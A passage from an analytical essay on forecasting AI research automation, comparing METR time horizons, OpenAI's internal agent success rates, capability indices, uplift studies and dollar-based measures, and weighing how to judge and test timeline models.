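METR chose tasks that a computer can score, which excludes much ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real work. The AI does not have to coordinate or compete with anyone, and few tasks have limited resources or penalties for mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

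METR warns against some of the same misreadings. It timed people who were new to each project, so its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An employee who knows the code would need less time. METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when METR grades the work as a whole instead of running automated tests. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

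Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because a suite of artificial tasks can still show how quickly AI is improving at similar tasks. It is harder to tell how far this improvement carries over to work that nobody can check automatically. Reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new research direction.

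In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR included hard-to-check tasks that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America summarizes the results as reported by MIT Technology Review:

- **Designing evaluations.** AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. The staff did not consider a single one useful.
- **Scoring philosophical arguments.** AI systems judged the quality of arguments and did worse than people.

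On the first task, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently a design can just clear METR's bar and still not be one its staff would use.

These results matter most for forecasts of Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which requires AI to match the best human at choosing experiments. A coding horizon provides little evidence about that skill, and two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasting a date for SAR therefore requires assuming some relationship between coding and judgment, as the AI Futures Model does when it raises research taste along with effective compute.

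### What agents accomplish inside OpenAI

Some of the best evidence on real research work comes from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

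The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company produced its earlier figures. An AI classifier judged whether each session succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

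Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT on the November edition.

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
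| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. If the classifier misses some of these mistakes, the true rates are lower than reported.

Under Amdahl's law, the tasks at the bottom of the table limit how much research speeds up, so a high average would not imply a large speedup. Humans also still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI specialists cited by iXBT, although some who work on pretraining had developed solutions with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them thought he was still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

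### Naam's case against the forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that data like OpenAI's show the best-known forecasts to be badly wrong. He estimates that AI inside OpenAI completes tasks of about 16 minutes at 80% success, a figure he raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. By his comparison, ECI-based horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He puts the original *AI 2027* projection at more than 100 times the real figure.

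The two sources do not measure the same thing, and the differences account for much of the gap:

- **Whose time counts.** METR timed people who were new to the project. Naam reports that experts in a field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, a tenfold adjustment reduces the 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold, or about seven months at four months per doubling.
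- **Who picks the tasks.** METR gives every AI the same suite. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and the company cautions that they may have changed the mix as its models improved. If they moved to harder tasks of the same length, the success rates understate the improvement.
- **How success is judged.** METR mostly relies on automatic tests, which can pass work that a colleague would send back.

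Some forecasts already allow for a gap this large. The AI Futures Project's median requirement for Automated Coder (AC) was 125 years of human work on METR's scale. Dividing that by 33 still leaves almost four years of real work, which is a demanding standard. Naam's gap is a stronger objection to forecasts that treat METR's hours as ordinary working hours.

His evidence that the gap is widening is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. Taking the middle of each band as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fitting METR's success curve through the two points, gives these horizons:

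| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely moved, which supports Naam's view, and the October value happens to match his estimate. But the 50% horizon doubled nearly as fast as it does on METR's suite. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so their success rate now falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on METR's tasks.

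This calculation uses only two points per month, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest band, so they are much less certain than the 50% values. Still, it suggests the choice of success rate explains much of the dispute. Forecasters who expect companies to check AI's work, or to run several attempts and keep the best, have reason to use the faster trend. For a milestone that requires reliable unsupervised work, the slower trend is more relevant, and four months per doubling looks too fast.

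The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If this range is for a 50% success rate, it is 14 to 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, and the tenfold adjustment for experience would remove most of the difference.

Not all measures of real work show slow growth. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* noted that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. On November 9, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with a best score of 2.5% a year earlier. The index measures how often AI's work on paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's.

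### Capability has no natural unit

Naam's comparison at least uses the same unit, the hour, on both sides, while the ECI has no such unit. If Lewis is right that no scale of capability has equal steps, nobody can say that AI improved twice as much this year as last.

The ECI appears to have equal steps because of an assumption in its formula:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the AI's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit the scores of many AI systems on many benchmarks. If *α* is 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes depend on the choice of the logistic curve, and other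 curves can fit the scores just as well.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem, since the broad picture would look much the same with another one. He worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the AI systems of the day. If progress slowed while each new benchmark distinguished finer differences in ability, the index could keep rising at a steady pace. The formula can separate real progress from finer benchmarks only if the same curve, shifted and stretched, describes every benchmark, and Lewis finds that doubtful. The acceleration that both the ECI and METR's horizons showed in 2024 could therefore come from a shared flaw in measurement, in which case the two do not corroborate each other.

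METR measures time horizons in hours, but those hours are not a unit of capability. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (a little over five hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.2 doublings.

The same data can show "steady progress" or "exponential progress", depending on the measure. At 14 ECI points a year and about five points per doubling, the 80% horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, so the index plots as a straight line and the horizon as a steep curve. People who say that capability is exploding and people who say it is rising steadily may disagree only about which measure to use.

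A forecast depends heavily on whether it extends the time horizon by a fixed number of hours or by doublings. METR published its estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about two months apart. If the horizon kept growing by the same number of hours every two months, it would take about 50 years to reach 2,000 hours, compared with 30 months if it doubled every four months. Doubling fits METR's past data better, but beyond the longest tasks anyone has tested, the forecaster is assuming that the scale still means the same thing.

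Claims of acceleration are safest when they name the scale and the period. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to reports that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed. They were based on Anthropic's index, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for the assessment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

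The result also depends on which models the analyst counts. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From public models alone, a reader could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged growth.

Lewis's argument mostly doesn't affect rankings, since an AI that scores higher on a broad set of tests is probably better. But it weakens any model that treats a change in an index's slope as evidence that AI research has sped up by the same factor.

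### Uplift in experiments and in surveys

Uplift compares the time a piece of work takes with and without AI, so its unit is clear. It is hard to measure because nobody does the same work both ways.

METR studied this by randomly assigning whether developers could use AI on each task. In early 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR then began a larger study, which had around 40 developers and 300 completed tasks as of its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

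The repeat study gave uplifts between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks these are too low because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Developers who declined to take part, or withheld tasks they would do only with AI, were probably the ones AI helped most. The experiment also predates the strongest current models.

The 4x estimate from Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers. It does not correct for an error that most respondents share, such as the one made by developers in METR's first study. Infobae reports that by October, some employees in informal polls put their speedup as high as 12x. METR called those polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

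The range between experiment and survey changes the forecast considerably. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged and each estimate as the starting point in August 2026, the three-parameter model gives these dates for AC:

| Present uplift | Source of the estimate | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's experiment | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | High end of METR's experiment | Spring 2029 |
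| 2x | Kokotajlo's judgment | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic's staff | Autumn 2027 |

METR's study is biased toward a low estimate and the survey's estimate is probably too high, so the true figure probably lies between them. This supports a figure near 2x, but less strongly than a direct measurement would.

OpenAI instead asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. AC is defined by a similar test of whether the company would give up all its human software engineers. If the remaining 60% of a team could do with agents what the full team does without them, AI multiplies the team's labor by about 1.7. This estimate assumes that output is proportional to headcount, and it still rests on opinion, but people may find it easier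 to picture losing colleagues than to guess a speedup.

METR has also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to an exploratory analysis that estimates time savings from transcripts of coding agents' work.

Counts of AI activity are a poor measure of uplift. At OpenAI, the time agents spend working grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. OpenAI does not treat this as an elevenfold increase in progress, because the tasks hardest to automate still limit the pace.

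### Revenue and other measures in dollars

Revenue avoids several of these problems. A company can't raise it by training on a benchmark, because customers choose the tasks, judge the results, and stop paying if the work is bad.

But revenue also depends on how willing people are to use AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's scale will not by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Revenue therefore understates capability when trust lags, and it may jump without any change in the technology if trust suddenly catches up.

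For forecasts of automated AI research, a larger problem is that revenue excludes a company's own use of AI, which is the activity that automation-based models are meant to predict. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest 10% of users reached about $23,000.

METR has proposed a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon," that applies directly to research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. The calculation includes the cost of running the AI, the compute for experiments and the human's time.

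METR estimated expenditure horizons for six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. The models worked on an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

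Unlike a time horizon, this measure gives credit for partial progress and counts the cost of failed attempts. However, a computer can still verify whether a training run got faster, so the measure does not test the judgment that METR's staff found lacking in AI-designed evaluations. It also covers only one project, and METR considers the estimate of human cost very uncertain, so forecasters do not yet have a trend to extrapolate.

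## What should decide which model is least flawed?

Every quantity that timeline models extrapolate has known defects, so choosing a model means choosing which defects to accept. How plausible a model's date seems is a poor guide, because people tend to find a date plausible when it matches what they already believed. Seven questions work better, and a reader can ask them of any model without waiting for the milestone.

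### Does the milestone match the decision?

A forecast helps with a decision only if the predicted event would change what the person should do. In the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The costs of law school come first and the return is spread over a whole career, so the student needs to know when AI could do most of a lawyer's work. Of the milestones in this field, TED-AI is the closest to that point.

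The three-parameter uplift model fails this test for the student because the date it gives is for AC, which covers only coding. The AI Futures Model gives a date for TED-AI, but the AI Futures Project describes the step from AI research ability to general ability as very rough. For someone planning around the automation of AI research, Kwa's milestone is close to ideal.

Even within AI research, a coding milestone can mislead. In an analysis of uplift among Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) uses this formula:

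research output = (code output)^*β* × (other output)^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of working time that researchers spend on code, and is unrelated to the *β* in Kwa's model. If AI speeds up only the coding, a researcher's uplift is the coding uplift raised to the power *β*. If researchers spend 40% of their time on code, the 20x coding uplift that Kokotajlo requires for AC would make them about 3.3 times as productive. A forecast of when AC arrives is therefore not a forecast of when research becomes 20 times as fast.

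### Are the inputs measured?

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Kwa likewise calls his inputs educated guesses. In his METR note, he says that a colleague, David Rein, would use a narrower range for 1/*v*, from 2.1 to 4.2 instead of 1.5 to 4.2. At the model's starting growth rates, moving from the middle of Kwa's range to the middle of Rein's delays 99% automation by about seven months.

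Forecasters can replace guesses with data. Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over time, testing older models on the work people now give to newer ones, and counting how many tasks become automated each year. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research.

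Time-horizon extrapolation does best on this question because METR measures both the starting point and the past growth rate, though the measurements are rough. The METR (2026) note on the limits of time horizons says its author had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. At four months per doubling, that difference moves a forecast by less than four months, which matters much less than a wrong guess about how growth will change.

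### Does the structure have a stated reason?

Kwa gives two reasons for his S-shaped automation curve. It is the simplest way to turn any level of capability into a share of research automated between 0% and 100%, and he expects that once AI does more than half of the research, each further gain in capability will automate a constant fraction of what remains. Stating the second reason is useful because it lets readers disagree with it.

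Kwa finds the 105% ceiling in the AI Futures Model somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Project explains that with a ceiling of exactly 100%, humans would always be better at some important coding task, which it considers unrealistic. That justifies a ceiling above 100%, though not 105% in particular.

The benchmarks-and-gaps method of April 2025 did worse. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal pointed out that the forecasters guessed what the time horizon, its doubling time and the speed of research would be when AI reached the top of RE-Bench. They could have skipped the RE-Bench stage and started from METR's current measurements. The stage was partly left over from a draft written before METR published its time-horizon paper.

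Evidence can also give a reason to prefer one model over another. Infobae reports that METR estimates about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from the use of AI, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. If the estimate is even roughly right, a model needs a term for AI's help with research, which METR's trend line lacks.

### Does an unmeasured input control the date?

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs most affect the forecast date. The forecaster varies one input across its plausible range, holds the others fixed, and records how far the date moves. The forecaster then checks where the most influential inputs came from.

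The AI Futures Model fails this test when it relies on time horizons. Its doubling difficulty growth factor can move its forecast for AC by 21 years, and nobody can measure that factor well until AI has completed tasks that take people months or years. By then the milestone may be close. The three-parameter model does better because a good experiment today could narrow the estimates of its most influential input, present uplift.

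A sensitivity analysis can hide a problem if it tests too narrow a range. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI scores on RE-Bench would level off at 2.0, and reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 hardly changed their forecast. But their forecast required a score of 1.5, and as titotal noted, AI would never have reached that score with a ceiling of 1.4.

### Does the range of dates include doubt about the structure?

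Simulations usually vary a model's input numbers but keep its equations fixed. If an equation is wrong, the same error affects every simulated date. Kwa's model, which uses a single S-shaped curve, has this weakness.

The AI Futures Model covers more, because each forecaster now spreads weight over three ways of estimating what AC requires. In August 2026, the three estimates gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and the results feed into the same model of AI research. The AI Futures Project says the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift values.

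Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, widened his range by hand because he thought the model's forecast was too confident. It gave him a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

### Does the code match the write-up?

A reader who checks only a model's description may be evaluating a different model from the one that produced the forecast date. Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that scores would reach the top of the benchmark between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal read the code and found that the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had set by judgment, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

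Lifland said the curve had informed those dates. titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood after finding the judged dates in a table, but still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression. A graph the group had shared to illustrate its forecast had a similar problem. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the model used 10%. Lifland compared the graph with actual simulations and agreed it was unrepresentative.

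Careful measurement groups also make mistakes. METR (2026) reported in March that it had made an error in fitting its success curves. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong AI systems and generally lowered the 80% horizons of all of them. Many forecasters use those horizons as inputs, so the error entered their models too. Outsiders can find such errors only when the code and data are public.

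### Does the model make predictions that could soon fail?

A model that predicts only a date in the 2030s cannot be shown to be wrong until then. The AI Futures Model also simulates time horizons and uplift along the way, so new data can be evidence against it sooner. The *AI 2027* forecast's curve implied a task length for every month, so Naam could use data from OpenAI to criticize it.

Kwa's model is harder to check against the past. His METR note says a backtest is probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. But with mid-range inputs and a steady pace, the model implies an uplift across AI research of about 2.5x in January 2027 and 4.6x a year later. Kokotajlo's inputs to the three-parameter model imply a coding uplift of nearly 12x by January 2028. These figures cover different kinds of work, but the gap is large enough that good measurements of both could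 show which pace is closer to reality.

### What can statistics decide?

The simplest standard method for choosing between models is to compare how closely their curves fit the data used to draw them. It is also the least reliable, because adding parameters to a curve never makes its best fit worse.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading AI systems. The curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, and its growth starts to slow in June 2025.

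Information criteria correct for the number of parameters. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *N* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *N* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the data. Lower scores are better. With 15 data points, each extra parameter raises the penalty by 2 points under AIC and 2.7 under BIC. According to *Mono- and Polyauxic Growth Kinetics* (2025), a paper on fitting biological growth curves, AIC is more sensitive to predictive accuracy, while BIC suits large datasets where simplicity is a priority.

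Small samples need a stronger penalty, so a corrected version, AICc, adds 2*k*(*k* + 1) / (*N* − *k* − 1) to the AIC. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) uses AICc because it has at most 50 data points, and it counts one curve as better only when the gap in AICc is more than 10 three times in a row.

Assuming normally distributed errors, the S-curve of Ge and colleagues has an AICc about 34 points better than the exponential's. This overstates the S-curve's advantage because METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizons, not the horizons themselves. Still, many analysts would call a 34-point gap decisive.

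The curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the point where growth starts to slow. The curve put that point around June 2025, when the leading horizon was about two hours, which implies a ceiling near four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the bottom of the confidence interval for its horizon is above that ceiling. Ge and colleagues had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

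More data would not necessarily have prevented this. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) compares curves for the price of bitcoin, using about 6,300 data points, judging by its AIC and BIC figures. A stack of three S-curves, with eight more parameters than a simple power law, scored 2,547 AIC points better. Yet the paper concludes that AIC alone cannot identify the process behind the prices, because neighboring errors are strongly correlated and a flexible curve can fit their slow swings. Successive AI systems from the same company share data and methods, so their errors are probably correlated too, and METR's trend includes only a few dozen systems.

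A better test is out-of-sample error, the error on data that the forecaster did not use to fit the model. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies a version of this called leave-one-out validation, which estimates how well a model fitted to the other observations would predict each one. Four growth curves scored within about six points of each other. They gave these average dates for a 50% time horizon:

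| Growth curve | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Steady acceleration (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The four curves are similar over the past data, but only some of them ever reach the milestone. Leave-one-out validation can't settle this, because the omitted observations come from the same period as the rest. It tests how well a curve fills gaps in the record, but a forecast has to extend the record. GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are about 14 doublings apart, and the AI Futures Project's median requirement for AC is another 14 beyond Opus 4.6, so the forecast has to cover as many doublings as the whole record does.

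Broader evidence comes from the M competitions, which the researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized since the early 1980s. Teams forecast thousands of business and economic series, and the organizers score them on what happened next. In M3, which had 3,003 series, complex methods did not reliably beat simple ones. In M5, which had tens of thousands of related sales series from Walmart, machine-learning methods won. Complex methods did better when they had plenty of training data, which timeline forecasters do not have. This is a reason to start with a simple model and require evidence for each addition. It is weak evidence that a simple trend will hold for 14 doublings, because the competitions mostly tested forecasts over short periods.

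The competitions could rank methods because the organizers could check thousands of forecasts from each one. AC will arrive at most once, and if it arrives in 2029, that date will be consistent with several models, including some that were right by luck.

Information criteria also don't allow a fair comparison of the largest models, because they count only parameters fitted to data. titotal objected to using six, nine or more parameters when METR had only 11 data points. With 11 data points, the AICc correction is 3.4 for three fitted parameters and 180 for nine, and the formula is undefined for ten. But the forecasters set most of their parameters by judgment, so the formula would not penalize those parameters. People may choose values, perhaps without noticing, that lead to the date they expected.

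titotal drew six curves through the same 11 points, each with a story to justify it. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. Nobody had announced one by December 2026, which rules out the fastest curve and leaves several others standing.

### Is the "least bad" model good enough to act on?

Even if statistics can't show which model is best, a forecaster may still call one the best available. Lifland and titotal disagree about how much weight that judgment deserves.

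titotal thinks a model needs strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. In titotal's view, the April 2025 forecast had neither, and people were making life decisions because of it. titotal declined to offer a rival model, expecting that precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty".

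Lifland answers in the AI Futures Project's reply that everyone relies on some timeline. Someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI is assuming that powerful AI is far away, and someone who avoids all major commitments is assuming that it could be near. He therefore prefers an explicit model adjusted by intuition to intuition alone. He adds that publishing a flawed model lets other people correct it, and that they can use its intermediate predictions to update as evidence arrives.

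Lifland's first claim has only mixed support. In Epoch AI's 2023 review, the models' combined median was 44 years later than that of the judgment-based forecasts. Current forecasts are much closer to the judgment-based ones, so giving weight to those models would have made a forecaster's date worse. Lifland also now thinks his April 2025 judgment looks more accurate than the earlier date his model gave. This supports adjusting a model by intuition, but it doesn't show that the model improved on intuition. Lifland says his newer models seem far superior to his earlier, mostly intuitive estimates, but nobody can check that until more of the predicted dates have passed.

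His point about correction is stronger, since the group's own median shifted a lot after outside criticism. But corrections can come too late. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, and European politicians cited it in favor of austerity. Three years later, critics showed that a spreadsheet formula had left out five of the paper's 20 countries. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, but titotal's critique appeared two months after the scenario, so many of them probably never saw the corrections.

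titotal's standard has a different weakness: no forecast of an unprecedented event can meet it, including a forecast that nothing much will happen. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of titotal's technical criticism but argues that doing nothing is also a bet. It adds that most people underreact to AI, and that the usual responses to a short timeline, such as saving less for a few years, do little lasting harm if the forecast is wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks that titotal's demand for agreement with past data goes too far in several places.

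Showing that AI might automate coding by 2027 takes much less evidence than showing that it probably will, and a modest chance is enough to justify precautions that take little money or effort. But even the weaker claim requires a model whose forecast changes with the evidence. The accelerating curve of April 2025 did not meet this requirement, because it would have given a near date whatever starting horizon METR had measured. Being the least flawed model available is therefore not enough, because even that model may provide almost no information about the date.

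Someone who rejects every model still has to decide whether to go to law school. Lifland points out that even planning for extreme uncertainty requires rough probabilities. If powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance that it arrives during a three-year degree is 0.3%. Taking the views of AI company staff seriously makes that chance many times higher.

One way to proceed is to calculate what probability would change the decision. Suppose the degree leaves the student $400,000 better off if there is time to use it, and $200,000 worse off if AI takes over legal work first. If *p* is the probability that AI comes first, the two outcomes balance when:

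400,000 × (1 − *p*) = 200,000 × *p*

This gives a break-even point of *p* = 2/3. A student who can't say whether the chance is 10% or 50% should go in either case, because both are below 2/3, and doesn't need to settle which timeline model is best. The choice of model matters only when the plausible range includes the break-even point. In that case the student can look for a lower-stakes or more reversible option, such as deferring for a year, and decide in advance what evidence would change the plan.

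Hedging between timelines is sometimes impossible. *The practical value of flawed models* gives the example of careers in AI policy. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise in industry or a federal agency. A compromise could do badly in both cases, so the person has to weigh how much each career would achieve if its timeline were right. Even rough evidence about the timeline is useful for this. The essay leans toward acting on the short timeline because being unprepared could be so harmful, but concedes that false alarms may do more damage in policy than late responses.

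### How five models compare

The grades below are judgments based on each model's main published form. Adding them up would be misleading because the questions aren't equally important. A model with the wrong milestone is useless for a decision however well it does otherwise, whereas a mismatch between code and write-up matters much less once someone has fixed it. The two questions about inputs also have different consequences, since a single guessed input can ruin a forecast if it controls the date, while many are tolerable if they barely move it.

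| Question | Bio Anchors | Time-horizon extrapolation | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Three-parameter uplift model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the milestone match the decision? | Fair: suits long-term plans, but gives no date for automated research | Fair: the user can choose any task length, but only for tasks a computer can score | Good for AI research; rough for general abilities | Good for automated research; nothing on what follows | Fair: coding only |
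| Are the inputs measured? | Poor: the brain-based requirement is a guess, and the algorithmic trend came from image recognition | Good for the starting point and past growth; poor for the required horizon | Fair: some inputs rest on data, the rest on intuition | Fair: growth rates have data behind them, but the automation speed is a guess | Fair: estimates of present uplift run from 1.04x to 4x |
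| Does the structure have a stated reason? | Fair: the link from compute to capability has support, the link to biology much less | Fair: the trend fits the past, but nothing explains why it should continue | Good: the main stages have stated reasons, though some settings are arbitrary | Good: a short justification for each main assumption | Fair: follows from an S-shaped automation curve if effective compute grows steadily |
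| Is the date free of control by an unmeasured input? | Poor: a weak estimate of algorithmic progress delayed the date by many years | Poor: the required horizon and the curve's shape can move it by years | Poor with time horizons; fair with uplift | Fair: two guessed inputs matter most, but the date passes 2036 only if both are unfavorable | Fair: present uplift dominates, but better experiments could measure it |
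| Does the range include doubt about the structure? | Fair: several anchors, but fixed growth rates | Poor: most versions use a single curve | Fair: three ways to set the requirement, one model of research | Poor: every run uses the same S-curve | Poor: assumes a constant doubling time |
| Does the code match the write-up? | Good: readers can change the inputs, and no major mismatch has come to light | Fair: METR fixed an error in its fits; the April 2025 version had several mismatches | Fair: well documented, but the website showed an outdated uplift figure | Good: two main equations and a public notebook | Good: a reader can check it by hand |
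| Could its predictions soon fail? | Fair: compute and spending can be checked early, the requirement cannot | Good until AI outgrows METR's tasks | Good: gives horizons and uplift along the way | Fair: implies near-term uplift, but a backtest is not feasible | Good: uplift minus 1 should double about every five months |

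## How can a forecast be tested before its milestone arrives?

Nobody can compare a forecast for Automated Coder (AC) with the outcome until AC arrives, and by then the forecast is no longer useful. Before then, forecasters can test a model in four ways: run it on old data, score its predictions for dates that have already passed, measure how fast real events are moving through a written scenario, or check its inputs one at a time. Failing one of these tests counts against a model, but quite different models can pass the same test.

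### Backtesting

In a backtest, the forecaster picks a past date, runs the model using only data that existed then, and compares the output with what happened. Repeating this from several past dates shows whether the model's predictions are consistently too early or too late.

A time-horizon trend is easy to backtest, but the result can be no more precise than the horizon measurements. In April 2025, o3's horizon of 110 minutes and METR's doubling time of 207 days implied a horizon of about five hours in February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month. The size of the miss is uncertain because the interval around that estimate started at 5.3 hours and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

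Hindsight is harder to remove from a test than later data, because the model builder has already seen that data. Someone building a model in 2026 knows that growth sped up in 2024 and can fit a line that starts in that year. The line will do well on 2025, but nobody in early 2024 had that reason to choose it.

Backtesting is even harder for automation-based models, because the effect they predict barely shows in old data. AI automated very little before 2025, which is why Thomas Kwa, in his METR note, doubts that a backtest of his model is feasible. In his model, AI multiplies research output by (1 / (1 − *f*))^*α*, where *f* is the share of the work that AI does and *α* is about 0.21 in the middle of his ranges. If AI did 5% of the work, research output rose by about 1%, and if it did 20%, output rose by about 5%. Estimates of algorithmic progress in those years run from 3x a year to more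 than 16x, so a backtest could not detect a 5% effect.

A backtest could still check how the model handles compute, staff numbers and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It would provide almost no evidence about the speed of automation, one of the two inputs that affect Kwa's date the most.

### Scoring predictions that fall due early

A model that puts AC in 2030 usually also implies values for next year's time horizons, uplift or revenue. The forecaster can write those values down and check them next year.

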